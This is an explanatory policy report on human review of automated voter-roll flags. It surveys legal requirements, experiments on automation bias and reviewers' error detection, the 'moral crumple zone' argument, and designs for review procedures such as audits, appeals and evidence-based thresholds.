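An older federal law suits the problem better because it does not depend on the technology. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, an agency generally may not cut off someone's benefits because of a match between databases until it has independently verified the information. It must also notify the person and give them a chance to contest the finding. Both steps would have helped the voters whom Texas flagged. But the act mainly covers matching for federal benefits and federal payrolls, so it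 can give people more protection against losing food assistance than against losing their voter registration.

Each of these rules would treat the voter in the example differently.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Removal without meaningful human involvement, or a flag on which officials draw strongly | A law must authorize it and provide human review on request | The review can come after the election |
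| EU AI Act | High-risk use of AI, from December 2, 2027 | Trained reviewers who can override the system; an explanation on request | Probably covers some face searches but not most eligibility tools |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Removal without meaningful human involvement | Notice, a chance to respond and human review on request | The review can come after the election |
| Venice Commission code and declaration | An error in the roll, whatever its cause | A way to correct it, with appeals decided in days | Not binding |
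| Council of Europe AI treaty | AI that significantly affects human rights | Safeguards and enough information to contest the decision | States choose the measures; fixed-rule software is outside it |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Testing, oversight and, where appropriate, an appeal | Does not bind state or county election offices |

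## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that a competent person will notice when a machine's output is wrong. Researchers have tested this using tasks with known answers, so they can count how many of the machine's mistakes reviewers catch. In the experiments closest to election work, people compared faces, corrected test scores or chose between job applicants. No election officials reviewed flagged voters in these experiments, so the results apply to voter rolls only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

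### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight, and the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested how well such oversight works. In the summer of 2023 it recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany and asked them to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some of them received advice from a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

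To create a pool of applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. Participants also received a loan of 100 units, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

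Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third of them had no AI advice, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and warned the generic model's group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done, which gave them a reason to follow good advice.

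The professionals mostly didn't follow the models' advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

| Average result | No AI | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan units repaid by the applicants whom professionals chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
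| Loan units repaid by the applicants whom the model recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the applicants whom professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants whom the model recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, and advice did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by copying either model. But the models had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on these same applicants and never tested them on a separate group.

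The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals tended to favor women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model, discrimination against Italians increased. The generic model's effect on gender is less clear. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. But according to the detailed analysis in the longer report, the generic model reduced that preference, and its grades for gender had only a marginal influence.

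The professionals often ignored the model but still picked up its bias. They disregarded good and bad advice alike, rather than rejecting the discriminatory recommendations in particular, and the small influence the model still had pushed their decisions in one direction.

In interviews afterward, 13 of the participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Like county officials in Texas who received citizenship flags from the state, they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also pointed out that nobody had told them whether their choices were right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the model.

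These professionals knew only six facts about each applicant, the same six the generic model used, and couldn't look up anything else. An election official can usually find more information. A clerk reviewing a citizenship flag, for example, can search for a passport or read the registration form, which may settle the question.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

People often do worse than the advice they receive. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the largest recent summary, is a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step.

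The researchers found that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of the people without it. But among the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In an earlier meta-analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, published in 2024, they found gaps of 0.64 and 0.23, respectively.

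Whether people and machines do better together depends on what they are compared with. An office that wants to know whether software would help its clerks should compare clerks who use the software with clerks who don't. To find out whether clerks would correct the software, it has to compare the clerks' decisions with the software's own results.

The researchers also found that people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarizes the 2024 analysis as finding that human involvement, by contrast, helped more when people were better than the AI to begin with, and frequently made the result worse when the AI was already better. Losses were most common in tasks that required a decision, as reviewing a flag does.

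The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments. The 2026 analysis also left out rule-based decision aids and simple predictive models, which resemble Crosscheck and SAVE more than chatbots do. Its findings still suggest asking, when software flags a voter, whether the official knows more about the case than the software does. If the database lacks passport records and the clerk has the voter's passport, the clerk can judge the case better.

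### The ability to spot mistakes and the readiness to object

Counting overrides doesn't show how well a reviewer catches mistakes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analyzing oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. For a reviewer of voter flags, false flags are the signal and correct flags are the noise. The reviewer's performance depends on sensitivity, which is the ability to tell false flags from correct ones, and on the criterion, which is the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before objecting.

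Let *H* be the share of false flags that the reviewer overturns and *F* the share of correct flags that the reviewer overturns by mistake. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who overturns the same share of false flags as of correct ones has a sensitivity of zero, whatever that share is. A high criterion means the reviewer rarely overturns a flag.

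Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 flags and half of them are false, which is close to the share that Missouri withdrew from Boone County's first list. The clerk overturns 250 of the 500 false flags and 79 of the 500 correct ones. A supervisor complains that the clerk approves too many flags. The clerk then starts overturning flags on weaker grounds, and in the next 1,000 overturns 421 false flags and 250 correct ones.

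| | False flags overturned | Correct flags overturned | All overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | 250 | 79 | 329 | 671 |
| After the complaint | 421 | 250 | 671 | 671 |
| With better evidence | 421 | 79 | 500 | 842 |

The clerk now overrides the software twice as often and is right exactly as often as before. Sensitivity is still 1, but the criterion has dropped from 0.5 to −0.5. The last row shows a clerk who can also look up passport records. Sensitivity rises to 2, and the clerk makes 171 more correct decisions with fewer overrides than after the complaint.

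The lower criterion still matters to the people on the list. After the complaint, 171 more eligible voters and 171 more ineligible ones keep their registrations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that in signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on how good or bad each outcome is. If removing an eligible voter is ten times as bad as leaving an ineligible one on the roll, a clerk should uphold a flag only when at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure that it is right.

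A reviewer's sensitivity to a machine's mistakes depends on both skill and what the reviewer can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists conditions for noticing such mistakes, including that the relevant clues are accessible and arrive in time.

### How a recommendation lowers the bar

A machine's recommendation can change the standard a reviewer applies without anybody noticing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of the words. Some worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation or a tool for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

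Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than for people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion close to that of people working alone. They were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

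An investigator with a sensitivity of 1 and the study's baseline criterion of 1.16 would wrongly accuse about 5% of innocent people. Lowering the criterion by 0.34, the size of the shift, would raise that to about 9%. The investigator would also catch more guilty people, so a measure of overall accuracy might hardly change.

People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion for calling a theme real was no more stable. Solving a word puzzle is very different from reviewing a voter's file, and the participants were not professionals. Still, an office that judged its reviewers only by accuracy could miss a shift like this one, and the extra mistakes would affect eligible voters.

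The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation, but they warn that other features of those experiments could be the reason. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, explanations lowered the criterion most and didn't improve accuracy. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and still chose no better than those without AI. An explanation of a voter flag would probably help most if it gave the official something to check, such as the date of the record, rather than just more reasons to agree.

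### Automation bias or selective adherence

An official may confirm a mistaken flag because of automation bias, or because the flag fit a stereotype about the voter. Researchers call the second selective adherence, and it can happen with advice from people too.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both explanations in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Among the 605 people in the first experiment, those given the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those given the expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. But participants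 followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who are more like the people who review voter flags. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials can avoid selective adherence, but may do so only after a scandal of this kind.

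Finding no automation bias in this comparison doesn't prove that people weighed the evidence well. They could have overtrusted the algorithm and the expert equally.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively, trusting and following a mock crime-prediction system when it agreed with their professional judgment. Explanations made no difference to their trust. An officer who follows advice this way can correct a bad recommendation only if their own first impression is right.

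*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* describes an experiment in which education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed either to a person or to an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the score was attributed to an AI. When the score was too lenient, the attribution made no significant difference. The experts had seen the AI behind the harsh scores as more capable. The finding is worrying for election offices because a flag on a voter is always a harsh result, although grading an essay leaves more room for opinion than checking citizenship.

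Some American courts consult risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In an older experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people on an online work platform to predict defendants' risk. Those who saw a computer's score still predicted less accurately than the computer, and they couldn't judge how accurate either they or the computer had been. The scores also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

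Reviewers may treat two groups differently even if the software doesn't. In West Bengal, for example, a judge who found a spelling mismatch more suspicious when the voter had a Muslim name would add to any bias in the software's flags. There is no evidence that the judges did this. Detecting it would require comparing their decisions on similar files from different groups, because the average rate at which they upheld flags couldn't reveal it.

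### Checking matched faces

Face matching resembles several election tasks, including identity checks at polling places and searches for people who registered twice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that error rates of 10% to 20% are common when people match unfamiliar faces, even under ideal conditions and among professionals.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people in the United States compared 78 pairs of faces. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time, or wrong on six of the 78 pairs.

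The system's answers made people more accurate, especially when they had only two seconds to look. But on average they remained less accurate than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their final answers were worse than their first ones, so some people must have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Deciding before seeing the machine's answer did not prevent this, but the experiment wasn't a fair test of that precaution. All the participants decided first, so there was no comparison group, and the photographs were gone by the time the machine's answer appeared. A clerk who disagrees with the software can normally look at the signature or record again.

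The time limits were realistic for some election work. In West Bengal, a registration officer signing notices alone would have had six or seven seconds for each. Comparing names is a different task from comparing faces, but the officer would probably be no less inclined to rely on the software.

People can be worse at catching mistakes when mistakes are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when these made up half of the test, but nearly half of them when they made up only 10%. In the paper's experiments, Londoners judged 160 pairs, of which 16 were mismatches, with help from a system that got every pair right. The researchers told them that its accuracy on similar tests was over 99.9%. No participant got a perfect score,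 although copying the system's answers would have earned one.

Some participants saw the system's similarity score, and others saw only its verdict of "match" or "mismatch." The two groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict leaned toward answering "match" and were too confident about difficult pairs. A score, unlike a verdict, shows when a pair was close to the cutoff between the two answers.

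If reviewers of voter flags react to rare mistakes in the same way, false flags will be easiest to miss on lists that are mostly right. Perhaps 4% to 9% of the people on Wisconsin's 2017 list of suspected movers had not moved. An official who had just confirmed 30 correct flags in a row might not look closely at the 31st.

### Why stricter software can be harder to check

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false matches, but those that remain are the most convincing. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, using four commercial face recognition algorithms of similar quality. They collected pairs of different people whom each algorithm would accept as the same person at a lower, medium or higher security setting. The algorithm wrongly matched between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers at the lower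 setting, and between one in 100,000 and one in a million at the higher setting.

The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs without a time limit and without seeing what the algorithm had decided. They could catch false matches, but caught fewer at the stricter settings. Their success also varied with the algorithm, so two products that are equally accurate on their own may not be equally easy for people to check. The researchers picked the most similar pairs at each setting, so reviewers would probably do better with ordinary false matches.

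A search for duplicate voters needs a very strict setting because it compares so many pairs. West Bengal's roll of 76.6 million voters contains about 2.9 quadrillion pairs. If one pair of strangers in a million matched by mistake, a full search would produce about 2.9 billion false matches. A setting a thousand times stricter would still produce about 2.9 million. Because these would be the pairs that look most alike, an official with only the two photographs would be of limited use. Addresses, dates of birth and home visits would be much better evidence.

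Long lists of possible matches make the task harder still. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes older studies of professionals who had to find a person among photographs chosen by software. In one, trained examiners saw the eight most similar images from a collection of more than a million and answered correctly about 70% of the time. In another, examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 or 100 images. On longer lists they found the right person less often and picked the wrong one more often.

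In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or different people. Across three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. Later, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that reviewers relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the faces, but felt just as confident. Asking reviewers how sure they are may therefore not reveal that they are following the machine.

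### Where people improved the result

Reviewers can catch some of a machine's mistakes. The untrained people in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment recognized some of the false matches that commercial algorithms would have accepted. They hadn't seen the algorithm's answer, so it couldn't sway them, and the photographs contained evidence of whether the algorithm was wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not prevent discrimination by the generic model. They saw the model's grades first, and the six facts they had about each applicant helped so little that they did no better than chance without AI. The two tasks are too different to show which of these conditions mattered most.

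How people and machines divide the work is the best clue to what makes the difference. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, combinations did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the two, when each handled a different part of the task. The researchers treat this as a pattern to test, since the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense, because a person who repeats the machine's comparison with the same information can add little.

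People and machines also tend to make the same mistakes. Mueller and colleagues describe experiments in which the pairs of faces that people found hard were generally also hard for a face recognition system. Human review is much less useful if reviewers fail in the same cases as the machine.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a review of research from several fields, finds inconsistent benefits from training reviewers or showing them how confident the system is. Some professional face examiners reliably outperform untrained people, but passport officers in one study did no better than the public, even though they compare faces every day.

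The clerk in Boone County who found an employee's initials on a flagged voter's registration form was much better placed to catch a mistake than most people in these experiments. The form was evidence that had not been available to SAVE, and the clerk needed no special skill in judging software to spot the mistake. An official in West Bengal who had only two spellings of a father's name to compare was doing the same task as the computer, with less time and no new information.

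## Arguments for and against requiring a person to decide

Experiments that measure how many mistakes reviewers catch can't settle whether voters are owed a human decision. Brookings' *8 best practices for state election officials on AI* (2024) takes the position that voters are. It calls for trained staff to be involved in "all stages of election decisions" that use AI, and for officials to review every AI recommendation.

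Requiring a person to review every AI recommendation would be impractical if every result counted as a recommendation. SAVE alone has checked more than 65 million voters, and one person spending a minute on each result would need over 500 years of full-time work. The requirement is feasible if only flags count as recommendations. The term "AI" is also a problem. Brookings cites Wisconsin's list of suspected movers as an example of biased AI, but that list came from matching records. Brookings' concern about wrongful removals applies equally to software with fixed rules.

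### Why a person should decide

An election office can restore a registration that it cancelled by mistake, but the voter can't get back a vote in an election that has already passed. In a court fight over a seat on North Carolina's Supreme Court, the veterans' group VoteVets (2025) warned that the time for voters to fix their ballots might run out before the case ended, making it too late for potentially hundreds of them. It relied on a federal appeals ruling by Wynn (2014), in *League of Women Voters of North Carolina v. North Carolina*, which called the right to vote fundamental and treated restrictions on it as irreparable injury.

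This is a strong reason to resolve doubts before anyone loses a vote, but it doesn't show that a person has to resolve them. Software that left every doubtful voter on the roll would also avoid the harm, and an official who wrongly removes someone in October causes the same harm as a computer that makes the same mistake. In the North Carolina dispute, judges had put the ballots at risk. A vote by an ineligible person also can't be undone once the ballot is in the box, although that harm occurs only if the person votes.

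A second argument is that voters are owed reasons from someone who can answer for the decision. Voters can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play in an automated decision, including giving reasons, taking responsibility and protecting people's dignity. Some European lawyers go further and hold that a significant decision made by software alone treats a person as an object, even if the decision is accurate.

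But officials who only confirm a flag have no reasons of their own, and may just make some up afterward. Simple matching software can often give a better explanation, such as "your name and birth date match those on a death record from Ohio." The argument for a human decision is stronger when machine-learning software gives a signature a score of 38, since the voter can't tell from the number which difference mattered. The dignity argument seems weak if the official only looks at a file for two minutes, which doesn't seem to show a voter much respect. Crootof and colleagues describe a weaker version of that argument, in which the person matters because he or she can listen, consider the individual's circumstances and change the result. That version is more convincing, and it requires a meaningful review.

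People may also know things that are missing from the data. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct for this. The Boone County clerk who recognized an employee's initials on a registration form did much the same.

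One reply is to put the missing information into the software. Ben Green, whose experiment on risk scores appeared in the previous section, argues in a later article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), that if a tool leaves out something essential, the agency should fix it or stop using it. Adding passport records to SAVE supports this view, since it cleared many Missouri voters at once, including people no clerk had ever met. But nobody is likely to build a database of clerks' initials, and some local knowledge will never be in any database. Local knowledge also helps voters unequally, because a clerk is more likely to know a longtime neighbor than someone who arrived last year.

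The last argument for requiring a person to decide is that a faulty rule in a statewide program can harm thousands of voters in an afternoon, many more than one careless clerk could. An example from outside elections is MIDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people never checked, and if they didn't respond, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the accusations it made with no person involved were wrong. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

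Of the MIDAS accusations that a person reviewed, 44% were still wrong. The error rate without review was 93%, but the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much reviewers helped. Still, a 44% error rate is far too high for removing voters. People can also repeat a faulty rule thousands of times if their instructions contain it, as an Iowa official following Crosscheck's advice on registration dates would have done. Checking a random sample of a few hundred cases would have exposed MIDAS's errors sooner than reviewers working through their own files, because each reviewer saw only part of the problem.

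### Why a person may make things worse

Officials have abused their discretion over who may vote. Until the 1960s, registrars in the American South decided whether applicants had passed a literacy test or correctly explained a passage of a constitution, and they used this power to keep Black citizens off the rolls. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's test because it left the result to each registrar's discretion. Similar problems have appeared more recently in the courts. Green cites research on American judges who receive a computer's risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. The judges often overrode recommendations for release, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

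Automation, though, moves much of this discretion to whoever chooses the databases and sets the threshold. Florida officials used theirs in 2000 when they asked for loose matching, which affected every county. Colleagues can see a clerk's bias more easily than bias in a rule, which can pass for a technical setting. The law can also limit discretion by letting officials clear a flag on their own judgment but requiring written evidence to uphold it. A partisan official could still clear some voters more readily than others, but couldn't remove anyone without written evidence.

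Software's supporters also value consistency. Crootof and colleagues list treating similar cases alike among software's advantages, and warn that this is lost if people adjust every result. In the Texas citizenship check, for example, counties differed in how they treated voters who didn't reply. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is puzzled that lawmakers keep wanting to add a person despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including public administration.

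Software can compare cases only by what is in its data, so it can consistently treat different cases as if they were the same. In West Bengal, it gave the same result to a voter whose surname had two correct spellings as to one who had claimed a stranger as a father.

Green thinks that many policies require both consistency and flexibility but don't address the conflict between them. In one case, Wisconsin's highest court praised risk scores for helping judges sentence offenders. It then upheld a sentence because the score had made no difference to it, though there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence.

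The conflict is milder for voter rolls. Fixed rules mostly determine whether a citizen of the right age may vote, and few people want clerks to be flexible about those rules. A clerk's judgment is useful for the narrower question of whether a record is about this voter and still true. Software can find the records, and a person can answer that question without bending any rule.

Caution also slows the removal of outdated registrations. According to *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, federal law requires most states to send suspected movers a notice. If a voter neither answers nor votes, the state must wait until after the second federal general election, two to four years later, before removing the name. Voters don't return 69.7% of these notices. In 2022 Michigan had 8.2 million registered voters but only 7.6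 million residents old enough to vote, largely because some 900,000 entries, about 11%, were waiting for removal. Such figures have encouraged false stories about fraud and led to lawsuits.

Most of this delay has nothing to do with human review. A clerk could examine a file in ten minutes and still have to wait four years. An outdated entry also isn't an illegal vote. Some people see slowness as a strength. In a 2026 essay for the news site Common Dreams, a health informatics researcher defends a ten-day count in Washington, D.C., arguing that people need to be able to check the result. That is fair, but a four-year wait adds little protection if the voter never opens the notice and no official looks at the file.

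### The reviewer who takes the blame

The most serious objection is that a reviewer who can't change much may be worse than none, because the reviewer's presence makes a bad tool acceptable. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws in them. Some of these policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

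The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They approve results without checking them or override correct ones. Police in London, for example, believed that a face recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they actually were.

This leads to the second flaw, which is that a promise of human oversight reassures the public and so lets agencies adopt tools they would otherwise struggle to defend. Agencies can praise the software as more accurate than people and then, when someone points out its mistakes, answer that people check it. Green's example is a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a false face match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to put such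 a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses that term for positions like the officers', in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no instrument that showed the water level directly. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. The managers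 who had put off repairs and the designers who had left out the instrument got less attention.

Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Regulators treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilots a set amount of time to take over. Their certification covers the software, but not how well a pilot can suddenly fly the plane after hours of watching the autopilot. Under this standard, if the handover goes wrong, only the pilots can be found to have failed.

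Elish doesn't think people blame the human operator in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the case before the story became public. A wrongly removed voter is more likely to become news in the week of an election, before anyone has investigated, and the removal usually has an official's name on it.

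A county clerk who follows state instructions and cancels a citizen's registration because of a SAVE flag is in much the same position as the pilots. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such failures are often beyond the reviewer's control, and that the law should assign responsibility without scapegoating.

Green and Elish don't conclude that software should decide alone. Green wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they use it, show evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval. But Green's first flaw, that people oversee algorithms poorly, is probably overstated for voter flags. Much of the evidence comes from tasks such as predicting crime, where no document can settle the question the way a passport can settle citizenship. Green also mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.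 The claim does fit officials who see only the mismatch that the software flagged. The second flaw is a problem even with good reviewers, because a state can point to them instead of fixing its data.

Crootof and colleagues trace these failures to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." Lawmakers see that software does something badly, add a person who does it well, and expect the best of both. They overlook how working with the software changes what the person does. The three authors disagree among themselves about how far to trust machines and take no side on who should decide. They ask lawmakers to state what the person is for and regulate the whole arrangement accordingly. For example, a reviewer needs records and time if the job is to correct mistakes, but not if it is only to slow the process down.

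### Letting the evidence set the procedure

In the Bipartisan Policy Center's report, Morse and colleagues want the amount of protection for a flagged voter to depend on the quality of the evidence. An election office could act quickly on strong evidence that someone has moved, but would have to go through the full notice and waiting period if the evidence were weak. They suggest a strong match should usually include the name, the date of birth and at least one more identifier, such as the last four digits of the Social Security number or an address. Returned mail and a failure to vote would count as weak evidence.

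Under current federal law, returned mail and a verified match lead to the same wait before a suspected mover is removed, because the Supreme Court has held that states need no particular amount of evidence to start the process. The law prescribes no specific procedure for suspected noncitizens. Virginia gives them 14 days to respond. Nadra Wilson, who was born in Brooklyn, received her letter after the deadline because it had first gone to an old address. Morse and colleagues would instead mark such voters as "challenged" and let them confirm their citizenship at the polls, under penalty of perjury or in some cases with documents. Voters without the documents at hand could cast a provisional ballot. For now, Morse and colleagues would let offices use SAVE to confirm that someone is eligible, but not to disqualify anyone.

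This is better than one rule for all flags, but the proposed standard covers only part of the problem. Strong evidence that two records belong to the same person can be weak evidence of where that person lives now. In Iowa's Crosscheck data, about 10% of the people confirmed as registered twice had cast their only vote with the *earlier* registration. A grading system would have to rate both the match and the conclusion the office draws from it. The report's proposal to update movers' registrations instead of cancelling them would help, since a voter with the wrong address on file is easier to help than one who has been removed from the roll.

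### Four intermediate rules and two kinds of match

There are several compromises between reviewing every decision and reviewing none. An office could require a person only for decisions against a voter, as some states do by letting software accept signatures but not reject them. It could have a person review only appealed decisions or a random sample, or it could ban a tool until tests show that it works.

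Suppose an office compares its roll with death records and gets two lists of 1,000 voters each. Voters on the first list match a death record on name, birth date, address and full Social Security number. Only one of them is alive, a person whose death an agency recorded by mistake. Voters on the second list match on name and birth date alone, and 260 of them are alive. That number assumes the same error rate as the Crosscheck pairs that Iowa could verify, 26% of which were different people. The rate for death records might be higher or lower. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each case.

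| Rule | Confirmed death records (1 of 1,000 wrong) | Weak name matches (260 of 1,000 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes every adverse decision | 167 hours spent looking for one mistake | 167 hours, and up to 260 voters cleared |
| Review on appeal | One living voter must answer a letter | 260 must answer; if a quarter don't, 65 lose their registrations |
| Random audit of 100 cases | 10% chance of finding the mistake | About 26 mistakes found, about 234 left |
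| Ban until shown to work | Passes, and removals go ahead | Fails, and 740 dead people stay on the roll for now |

Having a person make every adverse decision wastes time on the first list. The reviewer would probably miss the one mistake anyway, since the death record in the file looks correct. On the second list, the same hours of review could save hundreds of registrations, but only if the reviewer can check information the software didn't use, such as a Social Security number or the address on the death certificate.

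Review on appeal works worst for weak matches. Green objects to rights to appeal in general because people must ask for help after the harm, and many don't know how. When the match is to a death record, the office also expects no answer, so it can't tell a living voter who throws the letter away from a correct match. On the first list, this is a risk for one person, and a quick way to restore a registration at the polling place would nearly remove it.

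A random audit suits the first list well. It probably won't find the single mistake, but if a change to the software made 5% of the matches wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one wrong match. On the second list, the office learns from an audit only that it should stop, and somebody still has to find the other living voters.

A ban protects the people on the second list, as long as it applies to the matching rule and not to the whole program, which may have produced both lists. A ban also requires a test that can't hurt anyone. North Carolina ran one in 2024, when ten counties tried signature software without letting it affect any ballot. Common Dreams reports that the software failed to match about 11% of signatures and that staff approved most of the ones it flagged. Green would ban some tools, such as face recognition for the police, no matter how accurate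 they are, but checking a voter roll against death records raises no comparable objection.

Green also proposes choosing between these rules by how much discretion a decision needs and how far the agency can trust the tool. Deciding whether someone has died needs almost no discretion, so Green's scheme lets software decide mostly or entirely alone when the match is trustworthy and leaves the decision mainly to people when it isn't. For the confirmed deaths, this suggests automatic removal, with regular audits and a quick way to restore anyone removed by mistake. For the weak matches, it suggests having a person decide using better records, or removing no one until those records arrive. Waiting carries little risk, because a dead voter's entry can do harm only if somebody else votes in that name.

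## How to set up a review that can change the result

An election office that has people check its flags must arrange the work so that they can find mistakes and act on them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets four conditions for this. Reviewers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the case, control over their own actions (which they partly lose when too tired to concentrate) and the intention to do the job properly.

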